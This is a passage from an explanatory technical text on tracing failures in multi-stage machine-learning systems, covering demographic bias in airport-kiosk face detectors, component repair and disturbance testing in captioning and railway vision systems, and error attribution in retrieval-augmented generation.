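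Lightness and age are measured in standard deviations from the average, while glasses and head covering are coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A volunteer of average age and skin lightness, with no glasses or head covering, has a predicted failure rate of 1.4%. Glasses multiply the odds of failure by nearly 7 and raise the rate to 9.0%. Without glasses or a head covering, the rate ranges from 0.45% for the lightest skin in the sample to 8.0% for the darkest. For someone with the darkest skin who also wears glasses, the predicted rate is about 38%. That figure is an extrapolation, because Cook and colleagues did not test whether the two effects strengthen or weaken each other. Of the four factors, an operator can change only glasses and head coverings, by asking people to take them off.

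Race dropped out of the formula because skin lightness already accounted for most of what race could predict. People who report the same race differ widely in how much light their skin reflects. Black volunteers still failed more often than white ones, but in the formula, lightness accounts for that gap. The researchers measured lightness with a colormeter on both temples, which guards against the measurement noise that produced misleading results in Howard and colleagues' simulations.

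The comparison put race at some disadvantage. Several groups were so small that Cook and colleagues merged them into "other", leaving three categories. Three categories need two fitted quantities and lightness needs only one, so with 624 people the penalty was 12.9 for race and 6.4 for lightness. But the result is supported by Sirotin and Vemury's report that lightness also predicted match scores better than race in the earlier test with 11 acquisition systems.

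### Changing the detector

Cook and colleagues suspected the face detector and checked with a replacement test. They ran three free detectors on two sets of pictures. One set contained the 622 pictures from System A. The other contained enrolment photos of all 624 volunteers, taken before the kiosk test to the standard of an identity document. For these photos, the volunteers took off their glasses and head coverings and faced the camera with a neutral expression in front of a grey background.

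The first detector was OpenCV's Haar cascade, a method from 2001 that searches for typical patterns of lighter and darker rectangles. The second, from another free library called Dlib, uses the directions of edges in the picture. The third was a neural network that also runs inside OpenCV. Its public files had last changed in 2018. A detection counted only if the box around the face included both eyes, the nose and the mouth. The table gives the share of pictures in which each detector missed the face.

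| Pictures | OpenCV Haar cascade | Dlib | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment photos (624) | 0.32% | 0% | 0% |
| System A (622) | 8.36% | 4.02% | 0% |

OpenCV's detector missed 2 people in the enrolment photos and 52 in System A's pictures. System A had acquired all 52 with its own detector, so their pictures were usable.

The researchers then fitted the same kind of formula to these misses for each detector, and race dropped out of both formulas. For OpenCV on System A's pictures, the modelled failure rate for people without glasses or head coverings ran from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% for the darkest. The upper figure is uncertain, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Glasses and head coverings also raised the rate, as they had at System B. Dlib's misses depended on skin lightness, head coverings and height, and its modelled rate rose from almost zero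 for the shortest volunteer to 22.8% for the tallest.

Either of two changes would have prevented nearly all of OpenCV's misses. Identity-style photos cut the miss rate from 8.36% to 0.32% with the same detector, and the neural network cut it to zero with the same pictures. The Shapley value would therefore assign about half the blame to the pictures and half to the detector. This split is little help to the kiosk's owner. Travellers in a fast-moving queue won't pose for identity photos, but the owner can get the better detector from the same free library.

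### Why a test on good photographs would have passed it

An engineer who tested OpenCV's detector on the enrolment photos would have seen two misses in 624 and no sign of a difference between groups. Cook and colleagues suggest that tests done before System B went into use missed its problem in a similar way, because they may have used well-controlled pictures or mostly light-skinned people. If a system fails 0.5% of the time on 95% of the people in a test and 20% of the time on the other 5%, its overall failure rate is only about 1.5%.

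Their data support the first reason more directly. The enrolment photos and the kiosk pictures show almost exactly the same people, so exposing the detector's failure required realistic pictures as well as a varied group of faces.

Many test collections also lack varied faces. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) ran a skin-tone classifier on widely used face datasets, including datasets made for fairness testing, and found no significant presence of the darker half of a ten-step scale in any of them. These figures are rough because the classifier judged skin tone from photographs.

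Commercial detectors also do worse on poor pictures than on clean ones. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021) tested services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on ordinary photos and on copies with added blur, noise, simulated weather and other faults. Error rates were far below 1% on the originals, but on the altered copies they were at least 7% for every combination of service and dataset.

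### The people missing from the pictures

Cook and colleagues did not run the three detectors on System B's own pictures. The people System B missed disproportionately had darker skin, glasses or head coverings, so the pictures it acquired contain too few of them. Any detector tested on those pictures would have looked fairer than it was. This is largely not a problem with System A's pictures, because only 2 people are missing from them.

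An audit of any later stage can go wrong in the same way. Suppose 1,000 dark-skinned and 1,000 light-skinned travellers use a gate, and its detector misses 200 of the first group and 10 of the second. The matcher wrongly rejects 8 of the remaining 800 and 10 of the remaining 990, about 1% of each. An auditor who sees only the pictures that reach the matcher finds nearly equal error rates, although the gate failed 208 dark-skinned travellers and only 20 light-skinned ones.

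The matcher may also be biased, but nobody can tell while the faces the detector misses never reach it. Suppose it would have rejected 50 of the 200 people the detector missed, because their pictures were too dark for it too. If the operator installs a detector that finds everybody, the matcher's error rate for dark-skinned travellers rises from 1% to 5.8%. The matcher then seems to have got worse, although the increase comes from faces it had not handled before.

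Face recognition researchers have long worked with pictures selected this way. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2008) presented *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a benchmark of 13,233 photos from news articles for testing whether software can tell if two pictures show the same person. They ran the Viola-Jones face detector on a larger collection and removed its false detections by hand, but they did not add back the faces it had missed. They acknowledge that this left few faces seen from the side, from above or from below. Viola-Jones is the method behind the Haar cascade, and OpenCV implements it, according to the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library that offers the benchmark for download. A matcher could therefore get a perfect score on these photos without processing the kind of face that System B missed.

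Most face datasets contain only faces that some detector had found. Yang, Gupta and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Fairness in Face Detection in Computer Vision Systems* that such datasets are no use for auditing a detector, since an auditor needs to know what it misses. The datasets also made it hard to measure how far a detector's bias carries through to the rest of a system, so they measured a smaller effect. A detector can find a face but draw the box slightly off. When they gave a classifier of facial attributes these boxes instead of correct ones, it became less accurate and the gap between men and women could widen. They recommend testing whole pipelines as well as their parts.

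### Gaps in the case against the detector

In the replacement test, OpenCV's face detector missed about as many people in another kiosk's pictures as System B did. The test doesn't show that a different detector would have fixed System B, because System B's camera may have taken worse pictures than System A's. Cook and colleagues never combined System B's camera with the other detectors, as the rallies would have done.

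System B returned many pictures that its quality check then rejected, and each person whose picture was rejected counted as a failure to acquire. Running the neural network on these pictures, which were already available, would have been a more direct test. If it had found clear, well-lit faces, the camera would have been ruled out as a cause. If the pictures were dark or badly framed, the camera would have been partly at fault. The rejections also don't show how many of the 44 failures began with the detector and how many with some other rule in the quality check.

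The replacement test also covered only part of the kiosk's detector. System B combined OpenCV's face and eye detectors, but Cook and colleagues retested only the face detector. The eye detector might account for some of the failures among people with glasses.

Because everybody used System A first, the order of use could have affected the comparison. Practice on System A should have helped people on System B, making System B look better than it was, though habits learned at System A's automatic kiosk might have caused trouble at System B's, which had an operator. Neither effect would easily explain why failures rose with darker skin. Having half the volunteers start with System B would have shown whether the order mattered.

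The mismatch is clearer for age. At System B, the modelled failure rate rose from 0.5% for the youngest volunteer to 4.4% for the oldest, but the final formulas for OpenCV and Dlib on System A's pictures did not include age. Cook and colleagues conclude that the age effect may not have come from the detector. Something else about System B, perhaps the way people interacted with it, may have made it harder for older people to use.

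The skin effect reappeared, but the gap between the darkest and lightest skin was 7.6 percentage points at System B, compared with 24.1 points for OpenCV on System A's pictures. System B had only 44 failures and OpenCV had 52, so chance could account for much of that difference. A person-by-person comparison would have been more informative, but Cook and colleagues do not report how many people System B and OpenCV both missed.

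The neural network's perfect score also calls for some caution, because System A's own detector had already accepted all 622 of those pictures. Even without this selection, zero misses in 622 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.5%.

The detector is still the best-supported explanation. OpenCV reproduced three of System B's four risk factors and roughly its overall failure rate, using pictures from a kiosk that had failed for almost no one. No one knows how much of the 7.05% a new detector would have removed. Cook and colleagues recommend that maintainers of standard libraries phase out older detectors when a better one is as easy to use, though they acknowledge that neural networks need more training data and can need more computing power.

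### Face detectors on benchmark photographs

Other researchers have found that detectors do worse on darker skin, usually by less than in the kiosk. Yang and colleagues had annotators label perceived gender, age and skin tone for about 37,000 faces in WIDER FACE, a standard benchmark of crowded and varied scenes. They tested two versions of the RetinaFace detector and found that detection was worse for darker skin tones. The standard deviation of detection rates across skin-tone groups was 1.31 percentage points for the smaller version and 0.96 for the larger, more accurate one. These rates aren't directly comparable with the kiosk's, because they also depend on how accurately the detector draws the box.

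*WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) labelled 16,256 images from the same benchmark and trained a detector called YOLOv5 on them. In test pictures of matched difficulty, the detector found about 86% of Black people's faces and 90 to 92% of the faces in other groups. Leaving Black people out of the training pictures lowered the rate for Black faces to 83.5%, but leaving out Asian or Indian people caused no such drop for those groups. A shortage of Black faces in training could therefore explain some of the gap. However, one person assigned all the labels. The researchers also removed the most blurred, most hidden and smallest faces, which made the groups easier to compare but excluded many of the pictures a detector is most likely to fail on.

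They labelled perceived ethnicity because lighting makes skin tone hard to judge from a photo. Barack Obama appears with different skin tones in two of their pictures. This is a reasonable choice for a benchmark built from existing photos, but it means they can't compare race with skin lightness, as Cook and colleagues could because their volunteers were there in person.

Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, ran six detectors on more than 5 million altered photos. The detectors generally made more errors on people who were darker-skinned, older, masculine-looking or dimly lit. The skin result came from the only one of the four datasets with skin-type labels. Because the datasets did not mark where the faces were, the researchers treated each detector's output on the unaltered photo as the correct answer. Their results therefore measure how easily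 a detector loses a face it had found. A face it missed in the unaltered photo never counts as an error, so the method could miss much of the bias in a detector like System B's.

The group that fares worst can also change with the detector. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people who consented to their use and described themselves. RetinaFace did worst on men of African ancestry with fairly light skin, while another detector, MTCNN, did worst on men of European ancestry with darker skin. The dataset records pronouns, so "men" here means people who use "he". Results for one detector are therefore a poor guide to another, as the difference between OpenCV and Dlib also suggests.

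Detectors in this dataset were consistently more accurate for women than for men. For RetinaFace, Xiang and colleagues traced part of the gap to pictures with no visible hair, which for men often meant baldness. System B also failed more often for men, but sex dropped out of the formula once it included glasses, head coverings, age and skin lightness, so some of that difference came from those factors.

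Skin tone can mislead in the same way. Xiang and colleagues tested detectors that locate whole people and found higher accuracy for darker skin in their dataset but higher accuracy for lighter skin in another. For one of these detectors, the difference disappeared in pictures that showed most of the body. The kiosk study is less likely to have this problem because everyone stood on the same marker in front of the same camera, but its formulas did not include head position or how the face was framed.

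## Repairing and disturbing one component at a time: image captioning and railway inspection

Cook and colleagues could test their suspicion about the face detector because better detectors were free to download. Often no better component exists yet, and an engineer wants to know whether building one would be worth the effort. In 2011, Parikh and Zitnick had people stand in for parts of a person detector to find which part was weakest. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, also had people do the component's work. They asked people for specific corrections that engineers might later build into the system, and measured how much each one improved the final result.

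### People in place of components

The system they studied writes captions for photographs. A visual detector chooses words that describe the picture from a 1,000-word vocabulary and gives each a confidence score. An older statistical language model turns the words into 500 candidate captions without access to the picture. A reranker then compares the candidates with the picture and picks one.

The test used 1,000 photos from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned pictures. Five crowdworkers, people paid a few cents per small online task, rated each caption from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of them gave it a 4 or 5. At the start, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory.

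Other crowdworkers then corrected one component at a time. For the detector, they looked at the photo and added or removed objects and activities on the word list. For the language model, they removed captions that made no sense or read badly. They did this without the photo, because the language model doesn't receive it either. For the reranker, they looked at the photo with the ten best captions and chose up to three that fit. The most popular choice became the caption. After each correction, the remaining components ran again and crowdworkers rated the new caption. Correcting everything and rating the results cost at most $1,850.

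| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57.8% | – | – |
| visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| all three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

Correcting the reranker improved the system one and a half times as much as correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to be the best place to start. The language model had often supplied a better caption than the one the reranker picked. For 46.1% of the photos, no crowdworker chose the system's own caption from the ten they were shown.

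The comparison favours the reranker, though. It comes last, so the judges see whatever the crowdworkers choose, and the two groups probably have similar tastes. A correction to the detector has to pass through two imperfect components first. The human fix for the language model was the weakest of the three, because people could only delete its bad captions and couldn't write better ones. They deleted a quarter of the captions that had been the system's first choice, but most of those photos had other problems too. The 3% is therefore the gain from filtering captions, and a better language model might improve the system much more.

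Even a perfect reranker could satisfy most crowdworkers on only about 81% of the photos, because for the other 19.2% most of them found no fitting caption among the ten candidates. Correcting all three components reached 86.9% because the earlier corrections gave the reranker better captions to choose from.

All these gains assume a component as good as a group of people, which engineers may not be able to build. Nushi and colleagues suggest applying only some of the corrections to simulate a smaller improvement, but did not try it.

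### When a correction makes the caption worse

The caption for one photo mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57. The language model wrote an implausible sentence containing the word, and the reranker picked that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues call this entanglement, meaning that the components influence each other so much that nobody can judge one without accounting for the others' imperfections. A better decision at any of the three stages might have kept the blender out of the caption.

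Another photo shows a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector wrongly listed "computer". According to *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), which retells the example, the correction removed "computer" and raised the confidence of every object actually in the picture to the maximum. The new caption was worse: "a person wearing glasses holding a teddy bear sitting on top of a keyboard". The higher score for "glasses" probably made the system favour sentences that mentioned glasses. The language model had learned that people wear glasses and teddy bears usually don't, so the most probable of these sentences included a person.

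Nushi and colleagues call this non-monotonic error, meaning that an improvement in one component can make the whole system worse. Because of this, Ng's replacement test would not attribute the failure to the detector, even though the detector's list was wrong. The test correctly predicts that repairing the detector alone won't help with this photo, but it doesn't show that the detector's output was correct.

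The same problem appears faintly in the totals. When crowdworkers corrected only the objects on the detector's list, 69.1% of captions were satisfactory. Correcting the activities as well lowered the figure to 68.0%. Correcting only the activities gave 57.1%, slightly below the uncorrected system. That last drop is about 7 captions in 1,000 and could be chance, but Nushi and colleagues plausibly attribute it to the language model, which sometimes couldn't make a sensible sentence from the right verb and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". They advise improving the detector only together with a language model with more common sense.

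Retraining the later components on the improved output, which the crowdworkers' corrections didn't allow for, doesn't always avoid the problem. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed that a better model can make later models perform worse even after engineers retrain them. They found such cases in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images.

Still, the captioning components interacted much less on average than these examples suggest. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, and correcting everything together gained 29.1, so the interaction was only 1.6 points. Larger effects between pairs of components might have cancelled out, but the published results cover only five of the eight possible combinations of repairs, which is too few to check this or to calculate Shapley values. Baidu's self-driving system Apollo, which *Feature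 Interactions on Steroids* gives as an example of a larger system, has 18 learned models and would need 262,144 combinations.

### Fog on the railway

The method needs people who can recognise a good output from every component. Chowdhury and D'Souza's SETA avoids this need. The tester corrupts the input, rather than repairing a component, and checks which components' outputs change.

They tried it on a vision system for an autonomous railway maintenance vehicle. A detector finds objects such as signals, road crossings and speed signs in the camera image. Some of these objects trigger one of five classifiers that supply more detail, such as the limit shown on a speed sign.

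The tester runs an ordinary railway photo through the system and keeps the trace. Software then adds fog, snow, blur or noise to the photo, and the system runs again. SETA compares the two traces component by component, using rules about which outputs should stay the same when the weather changes but the scene does not. Testers call such rules metamorphic relations. A classifier must give the same label both times. The detector must not find any new objects, and the objects it still finds must keep their labels and almost the same position. Nobody has to label the photo, because the output for the clear photo serves as the reference.

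A test counts as a failure if at least one component breaks a rule. For each component *i*, SETA calculates a failure contribution:

FC(i) = failed tests in which component i broke a rule ÷ all failed tests

One failed test can count against several components, so these scores can add up to more than 1. Dividing each by the total gives the attribution coefficient:

α(i) = FC(i) ÷ sum of the FC scores of all components

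Suppose a tester adds fog to 100 photos and 40 of the tests fail. The detector breaks a rule in 30 of the 40 failed tests and the speed-sign classifier in 20. Both counts include the 10 tests in which both components break a rule. Their failure contributions are 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 and 20 ÷ 40 = 0.50. Dividing each contribution by their sum, 1.25, gives attribution coefficients of 0.6 for the detector and 0.4 for the classifier.

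In the 10 tests with two broken rules, the classifier may have misread the sign only because the detector had drawn the box in the wrong place. The coefficients can't show whether this happened, and Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation, not causation. The tester could find out with a replacement test, giving the classifier the foggy photo with the box from the clear one. This wouldn't require a crowdworker, because the earlier trace already contains the box.

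The table shows the published scores for four of the ten kinds of disturbance. Three of the five classifiers never ran during the experiment, so they have no scores.

| Disturbance | Detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The detector has the highest score for all ten disturbances, so it seems to be the most fragile component. The paper labels the scores as attribution coefficients, but they can't be, because those should add up to 1 across the components and the rows add up to anything from 0.10 to 1.05. They can't be failure contributions either, because every failed test has at least one broken rule, so those scores would have to add up to 1 or more. They may be the rates at which each component broke its rules, in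 which case they still rank the components by fragility but don't show what share of the failures each one caused.

The detector's rules also have a serious gap, because they forbid new objects but allow lost ones. A detector that finds nothing in the fog breaks no rule, yet a missed signal could be the most dangerous error on a railway. The low scores for noise might mean that the detector handles noise well, or that it found too little in the noisy pictures to check. The published procedure makes this worse, because when a test fails, it also adds to the count of any component that ran on only one of the two pictures. If the detector misses a speed sign in the fog, the speed-sign classifier doesn't run on that picture, and the procedure can count the detector's mistake against the classifier.

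Chowdhury and D'Souza tested SETA by using it to estimate the accuracy of three image classifiers that work side by side. The estimates were within 2 percentage points of the measured accuracies. They report that SETA identified the least accurate classifier, their own custom network, but the measured accuracy of another network was 0.16 points lower. That difference hardly matters. The test's greater weakness is that these classifiers don't pass anything to each other, so it can't show whether SETA can trace an error from one component to the next.

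### How far a disturbance spreads

SETA records whether a component's output changed, but a small change in one component may cause a large one in the next. Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, measured this in two chat systems in commercial use. For each pair of connected components, they calculated a sensitivity:

σ(i→j) = average of (change in the output of j ÷ change in the output of i)

How a change is measured depends on the type of output. For a set of documents, the change is the share that the two runs don't have in common, and for text, it is a distance between embeddings. If a search query changes by 0.2 and the documents it finds change by 0.4, the ratio is 2 and the search has amplified the disturbance. A ratio below 1 means the second component has absorbed some of it.

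Component outputs also varied without any outside disturbance. Nilayam and Nayak sent the first system 500 questions three times each, with settings meant to make the language models give the same output each time. At least one component's output still differed in 92.4% of the comparisons between runs of the same question.

In this system, one component rewrites the user's question before the search. The search shrank most changes passed on by the rewriter, with a median ratio of 0.65, where 1 means a change stays the same size. A minority of changes grew, some to about seven times their size, because altering one word in the query could bring back different documents. These raised the average ratio to 1.13. A component that is steady most of the time but occasionally jumps can therefore have an average near 1.

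Nilayam and Nayak also disturbed the system by swapping the rewriter's instructions. The system then took a different path, for instance by calling another tool, in 37.5% of the comparisons, against 12.9% when they only repeated the question. Part of this increase may come from the choice of questions, because they ran the swaps on 115 questions that were already close to a tipping point. Changing a label that another component had put on the conversation altered the path almost as often, in 36.5% of cases. Counting changed paths alone would not reveal that the two disturbances acted differently. Swapping the instructions acted through the search, while changing the label acted directly on the component that plans the next step.

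In the second system, the least stable component was a reranker, which puts the search results in order. Small changes in one of the earlier planning models had grown ninefold by the time they reached the reranker, but the component that writes the answer absorbed about two thirds of the reranker's changes. The reranker therefore varied a great deal but made little difference to the answer. The team tried removing it, and Nilayam and Nayak report that answers became better, steadier and faster, though they give no figures. This trial, a kind of replacement test, justified leaving the reranker out, since the sensitivities had only raised the suspicion that it wasn't useful.

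The measurements can also reveal a faulty component test. Nilayam and Nayak compared each component's output in the first system with the company's stored test answers. The mismatch was unusually large wherever those answers listed document passages, because engineers had raised the number of passages the search returned from 10 to 20 without updating the answers. Anyone testing the components separately would have blamed the components for a fault in the test.

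### Fragile components and wrong ones

Disturbance tests cost much less than hiring crowdworkers, and they can cover conditions that haven't occurred yet. Repair tests only help explain failures already in the test set. For example, an operator can add fog to summer photos to learn which component is likely to fail in foggy November weather.

But how much an output changes doesn't show whether it's right. Suppose the company's document assistant returns the 2019 handbook every time anyone asks about leave. SETA and QUIVER wouldn't flag its search, because the results are stable, but a replacement test with the current handbook would reveal the error. The second chat system's reranker, by contrast, was very unstable but wasn't worth repairing. So it makes sense to use disturbances to choose the suspects and repairs to decide where to spend the money.

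### How often components interact

Repairing components one at a time works only if the value of each repair doesn't depend much on the state of the other components. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*. Tools such as DSPy and TextGrad automatically rewrite the prompts of all the language models in a system. One argument for tuning these prompts together is that the best prompt for one model may depend on the prompts of the others.

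For example, suppose a system has two agents, each with ten possible prompts. A tester runs all 100 pairs of prompts on the same questions, much as the DHS rallies paired every camera with every algorithm, and looks for pairs that score better or worse than the two prompts' separate averages would predict. The F statistic compares the size of these differences with the variation expected from chance alone, so it should be about 1 if the prompts don't interact.

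Zhang and colleagues found no significant interaction in 18,000 evaluations of such prompt combinations. Every F value was below 1, and every p-value was above 0.52. They recommend running this kind of test, which costs about $80, before paying for joint tuning.

This is good evidence that the prompts in these systems can be tuned separately. It is weaker evidence about components in general, because rewording a prompt may not change a component very much. In 72 attempts to improve the prompts of systems built on the model Claude Haiku, 49% scored below a plain, untuned prompt. If prompts make so little difference by themselves, they are unlikely to interact much. The scores are also averages over many questions, which can hide failures on individual ones. The captioning system had striking failures on single photos even though its average interaction was 1.6 points.

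Adding or removing a whole component is a larger change than repairing or disturbing it. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five optional agent parts: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. The agent used a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer 100 questions that each require several facts. A formula that added up a separate effect for each part explained 91.6% of the variation in the scores, and including interactions between pairs of parts made its predictions worse.

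That figure makes the parts look more independent than they are. One can calculate from Liu's 32 scores that whether the agent has its search tool alone accounts for about 86% of the variation. The separate effects of the other four parts explain less than half of the remaining variation, and the rest is due to interaction or chance. The tool's effect is also inflated, because an agent without it lacked the command for submitting an answer.

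Liu does report parts that switch from harmful to helpful. Adding structured reasoning to an agent with only the search tool lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to one that also had planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. However, these scores come from single runs, and the agent that scored 0.254 averaged only 0.170 over ten runs, so much of the reversal may have been luck. With the stronger model Claude Haiku 4.5, the combinations Liu tried scored almost the same, so there was hardly any difference for an interaction between parts to explain.

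Whether two components appear to interact can also depend on what the tester measures. In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) combined three search models with two language models and asked each pair 100 questions about criminal law. They found no sign of interaction in how often the answers were correct (p = 0.962), but they did find one in how often the retrieved passages supported the answer (p = 0.017). Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.2 lowered the rate of supported answers by 9 or 10 percentage points with two of the search models, but made no detectable difference with the third, which Butler and Butler's own company sells. A tester who checked only correctness would have concluded that the search model and the language model could be chosen separately.

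## Wrong answers from document search: the retriever or the language model

The assistant that answers questions from the company's handbooks uses retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Engineers call its search program the retriever and its language model the generator. When an answer is wrong, the retriever may have supplied the wrong passages, or the generator may have misused the right ones.

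### From documents to an answer

A typical system works in five stages. It splits the documents into short passages, called chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system stores the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and retrieves the chunks with the most similar vectors. A reranker then compares these chunks with the question more carefully and keeps the best. Finally, the language model reads those chunks and writes the answer.

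Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built such a system and collected mistakes from nearly every stage. When splitting cut off the sentence that named a travel company's new booking platform, the system answered that the documents didn't specify it. For a question about financing at two companies, the top search results all concerned just one of them. The reranker once dropped a chunk about a man's eight-year prison sentence, so the system answered that a man with a four-year sentence had the longer one. The language model once treated December 2021 as earlier than October 2021.

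The index can fail too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mismatched embedding models among the reasons a search misses a document that is in the collection.

Some mistakes don't clearly belong to one stage. A user asked why the Philippines gets so many typhoons, and the chunk with the answer referred only to "the country", so the search ranked it low. Leung and colleagues count this as a splitting error, but a search that also used the neighbouring text might have found the chunk.

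### Scoring one answer claim by claim

Suppose the full answer to the leave question makes four claims: five days carry over, a manager has to approve them, the employee has to take them by the end of March, and part-time staff get a proportional share. The search returns four passages. One from the current handbook covers approval and the March deadline, and another covers part-time staff. A third, from the 2019 handbook, gives the limit as ten days, and the fourth is about sick leave. The model answers that ten days carry over, that a manager has to approve them, that they expire at the end of March, and that the company pays for any days left over, although no passage mentions payment.

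*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a set of measures for tracing wrong answers to the retriever or the language model. To compute them, a language model breaks the correct answer and the system's answer into claims and checks which claims the retrieved passages support.

| Measure | Formula | Leave question |
|---|---|---|
| Claim recall | correct-answer claims found in the passages ÷ all correct-answer claims | 3/4 |
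| Context precision | passages with at least one correct-answer claim ÷ all passages | 2/4 |
| Context utilisation | correct-answer claims found in both the passages and the system's answer ÷ those found in the passages | 2/3 |
| Faithfulness | the system's claims found in the passages ÷ all its claims | 3/4 |
| Noise sensitivity | the system's wrong claims found in the passages ÷ all its claims | 1/4 |
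| Hallucination | the system's wrong claims found in no passage ÷ all its claims | 1/4 |

The first two measure the retriever and the other four the generator. For the whole system, Ru and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines the share of the system's claims that are correct (P) with the share of correct-answer claims that it includes (R):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Here P and R are both 2/4, so F1 is 0.5.

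These scores suggest causes, which the engineer can check with a replacement test by giving the model the correct page of the current handbook and asking again. Suppose the model now gives the limit as five days but still promises payment for unused days. Then the search caused the first error and the model caused the second. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) also supports checking claims separately. It studied eight systems and found that the weakest hallucinated in nearly half of their answers, but usually in isolated claims rather than throughout.

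Ru and colleagues tested every pairing of two retrievers and four language models on 4,162 questions from ten fields. Replacing BM25, a keyword search, with an embedding model called E5-Mistral raised claim recall from 74.0% to 83.5% and the F1 score by 2.4 to 3.9 points. Replacing the small model Llama3-8B with GPT-4 raised the F1 score by about 8 points with either retriever. The language model therefore seems to matter more than the retriever.

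Butler and Butler found the opposite in their 2026 test on criminal law. Their best embedding model raised the share of correct answers by 17.5 percentage points over the next best, while their two language models differed by only 1.6 points. These results are compatible because such experiments show which component varies most among the versions tested. The embedding models in this test found the right passage 52% to 86% of the time, while both language models were among the best available. Butler and Butler also worded the questions as differently as possible from the passages, which makes searching harder. An operator choosing from other versions may get a different result.

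### Whether the passages are enough

Claim recall requires the correct answer, which an operator doesn't have when a real user asks something new. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a test that doesn't need the correct answer. A context is sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, a passage that places Ali in Paris isn't sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a passage that mentions Ali's train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

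The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. Checking only whether the correct answer appeared in the passages matched 81%.

They then used this automatic rater on three question sets. In one of them, Musique, the supplied passages were insufficient to answer 55.4% of the sampled questions. An engineer who gives a model a benchmark's "correct documents" should therefore check that they contain the answer before attributing an error to the model.

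The leading models of 2024 still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. Some questions needed only a yes or no, and for others the model had learned the answer in training or filled in a missing step. The rater had also wrongly labeled some passages insufficient. Except where the label was wrong, a correct answer hides a search failure, as with the 2 lucky answers among the leave assistant's 100. The assistant can later start giving wrong answers without being changed, for instance when the company changes its policy and the answer the model learned is no longer true.

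A correct answer without the expected passage may be luck, but the search may also have found other passages that support it. In Butler and Butler's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77 of 100 questions correctly with a search that found the labelled passage for only 52, so at least 25 correct answers came without that passage. The retrieved text supported 96 of the 100 answers, so at least 21 of those 25 had support from other passages, which means the search had worked and the label was too narrow.

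Sufficient passages can also be wrong, which Joren and colleagues deliberately allow. The passages for the leave question would probably pass their test, because "ten days" is a plausible answer. That claim is also faithful to the 2019 handbook, so neither measure would flag it. Ru and colleagues' results suggest this is common. In their eight systems, 78% to 92% of the claims counted as wrong were in the retrieved text. These figures overstate the problem, because they counted any claim missing from the reference answer as wrong, even if it was true.

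### When models should decline to answer

When a search returns poor passages, a model can avoid a wrong answer by declining to answer, but the 2024 models that Joren and colleagues tested often answered anyway. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents but only 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is expected, because documents help models answer more questions, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages didn't contain enough information.

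Many newer models are better at declining to answer when the evidence is insufficient. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on questions about satellite images and always allowed "insufficient evidence" as an answer. On questions where that was the correct answer, ten models chose it in at least 30 of 36 runs, but Gemini 3 Flash chose it in only 5. Some models now decline too often. GPT-6 Astra declined in 38.8% of runs on one group of answerable questions. These tasks involve images, and offering the option probably makes declining easier, so the rates may not carry over to document search.

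According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), research on small models has found that telling them to decline to answer works well when the evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which a plausible wrong answer had replaced the right one. It is unsurprising that misleading passages are harder to handle, since an altered passage may contain nothing that looks wrong.

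A failed search can cause a refusal. In a test of commercial products, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) counted 289 refusals by CustomGPT.ai, excluding questions deliberately written to have no answer. In 258 of them, the search had returned no sources. But in a third of one vendor's failures in a pilot run, the retrieved text contained the right answer and the model either declined to answer or answered incorrectly.

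### Assigning each error to a stage

Developers with thousands of errors need an automatic way to sort them. Leung and colleagues' program first checks whether the language model received enough of the relevant text. If it did, the program attributes the error to the model. If not, it checks whether the reranker lost the text, and then whether the fault lies in the search or in how the documents were split. The researchers also labelled 377 errors by hand with the earliest stage that went wrong. The program's answer matched theirs for only 57.8% of the errors, and it attributed 122 errors to the language model, compared with their 93.

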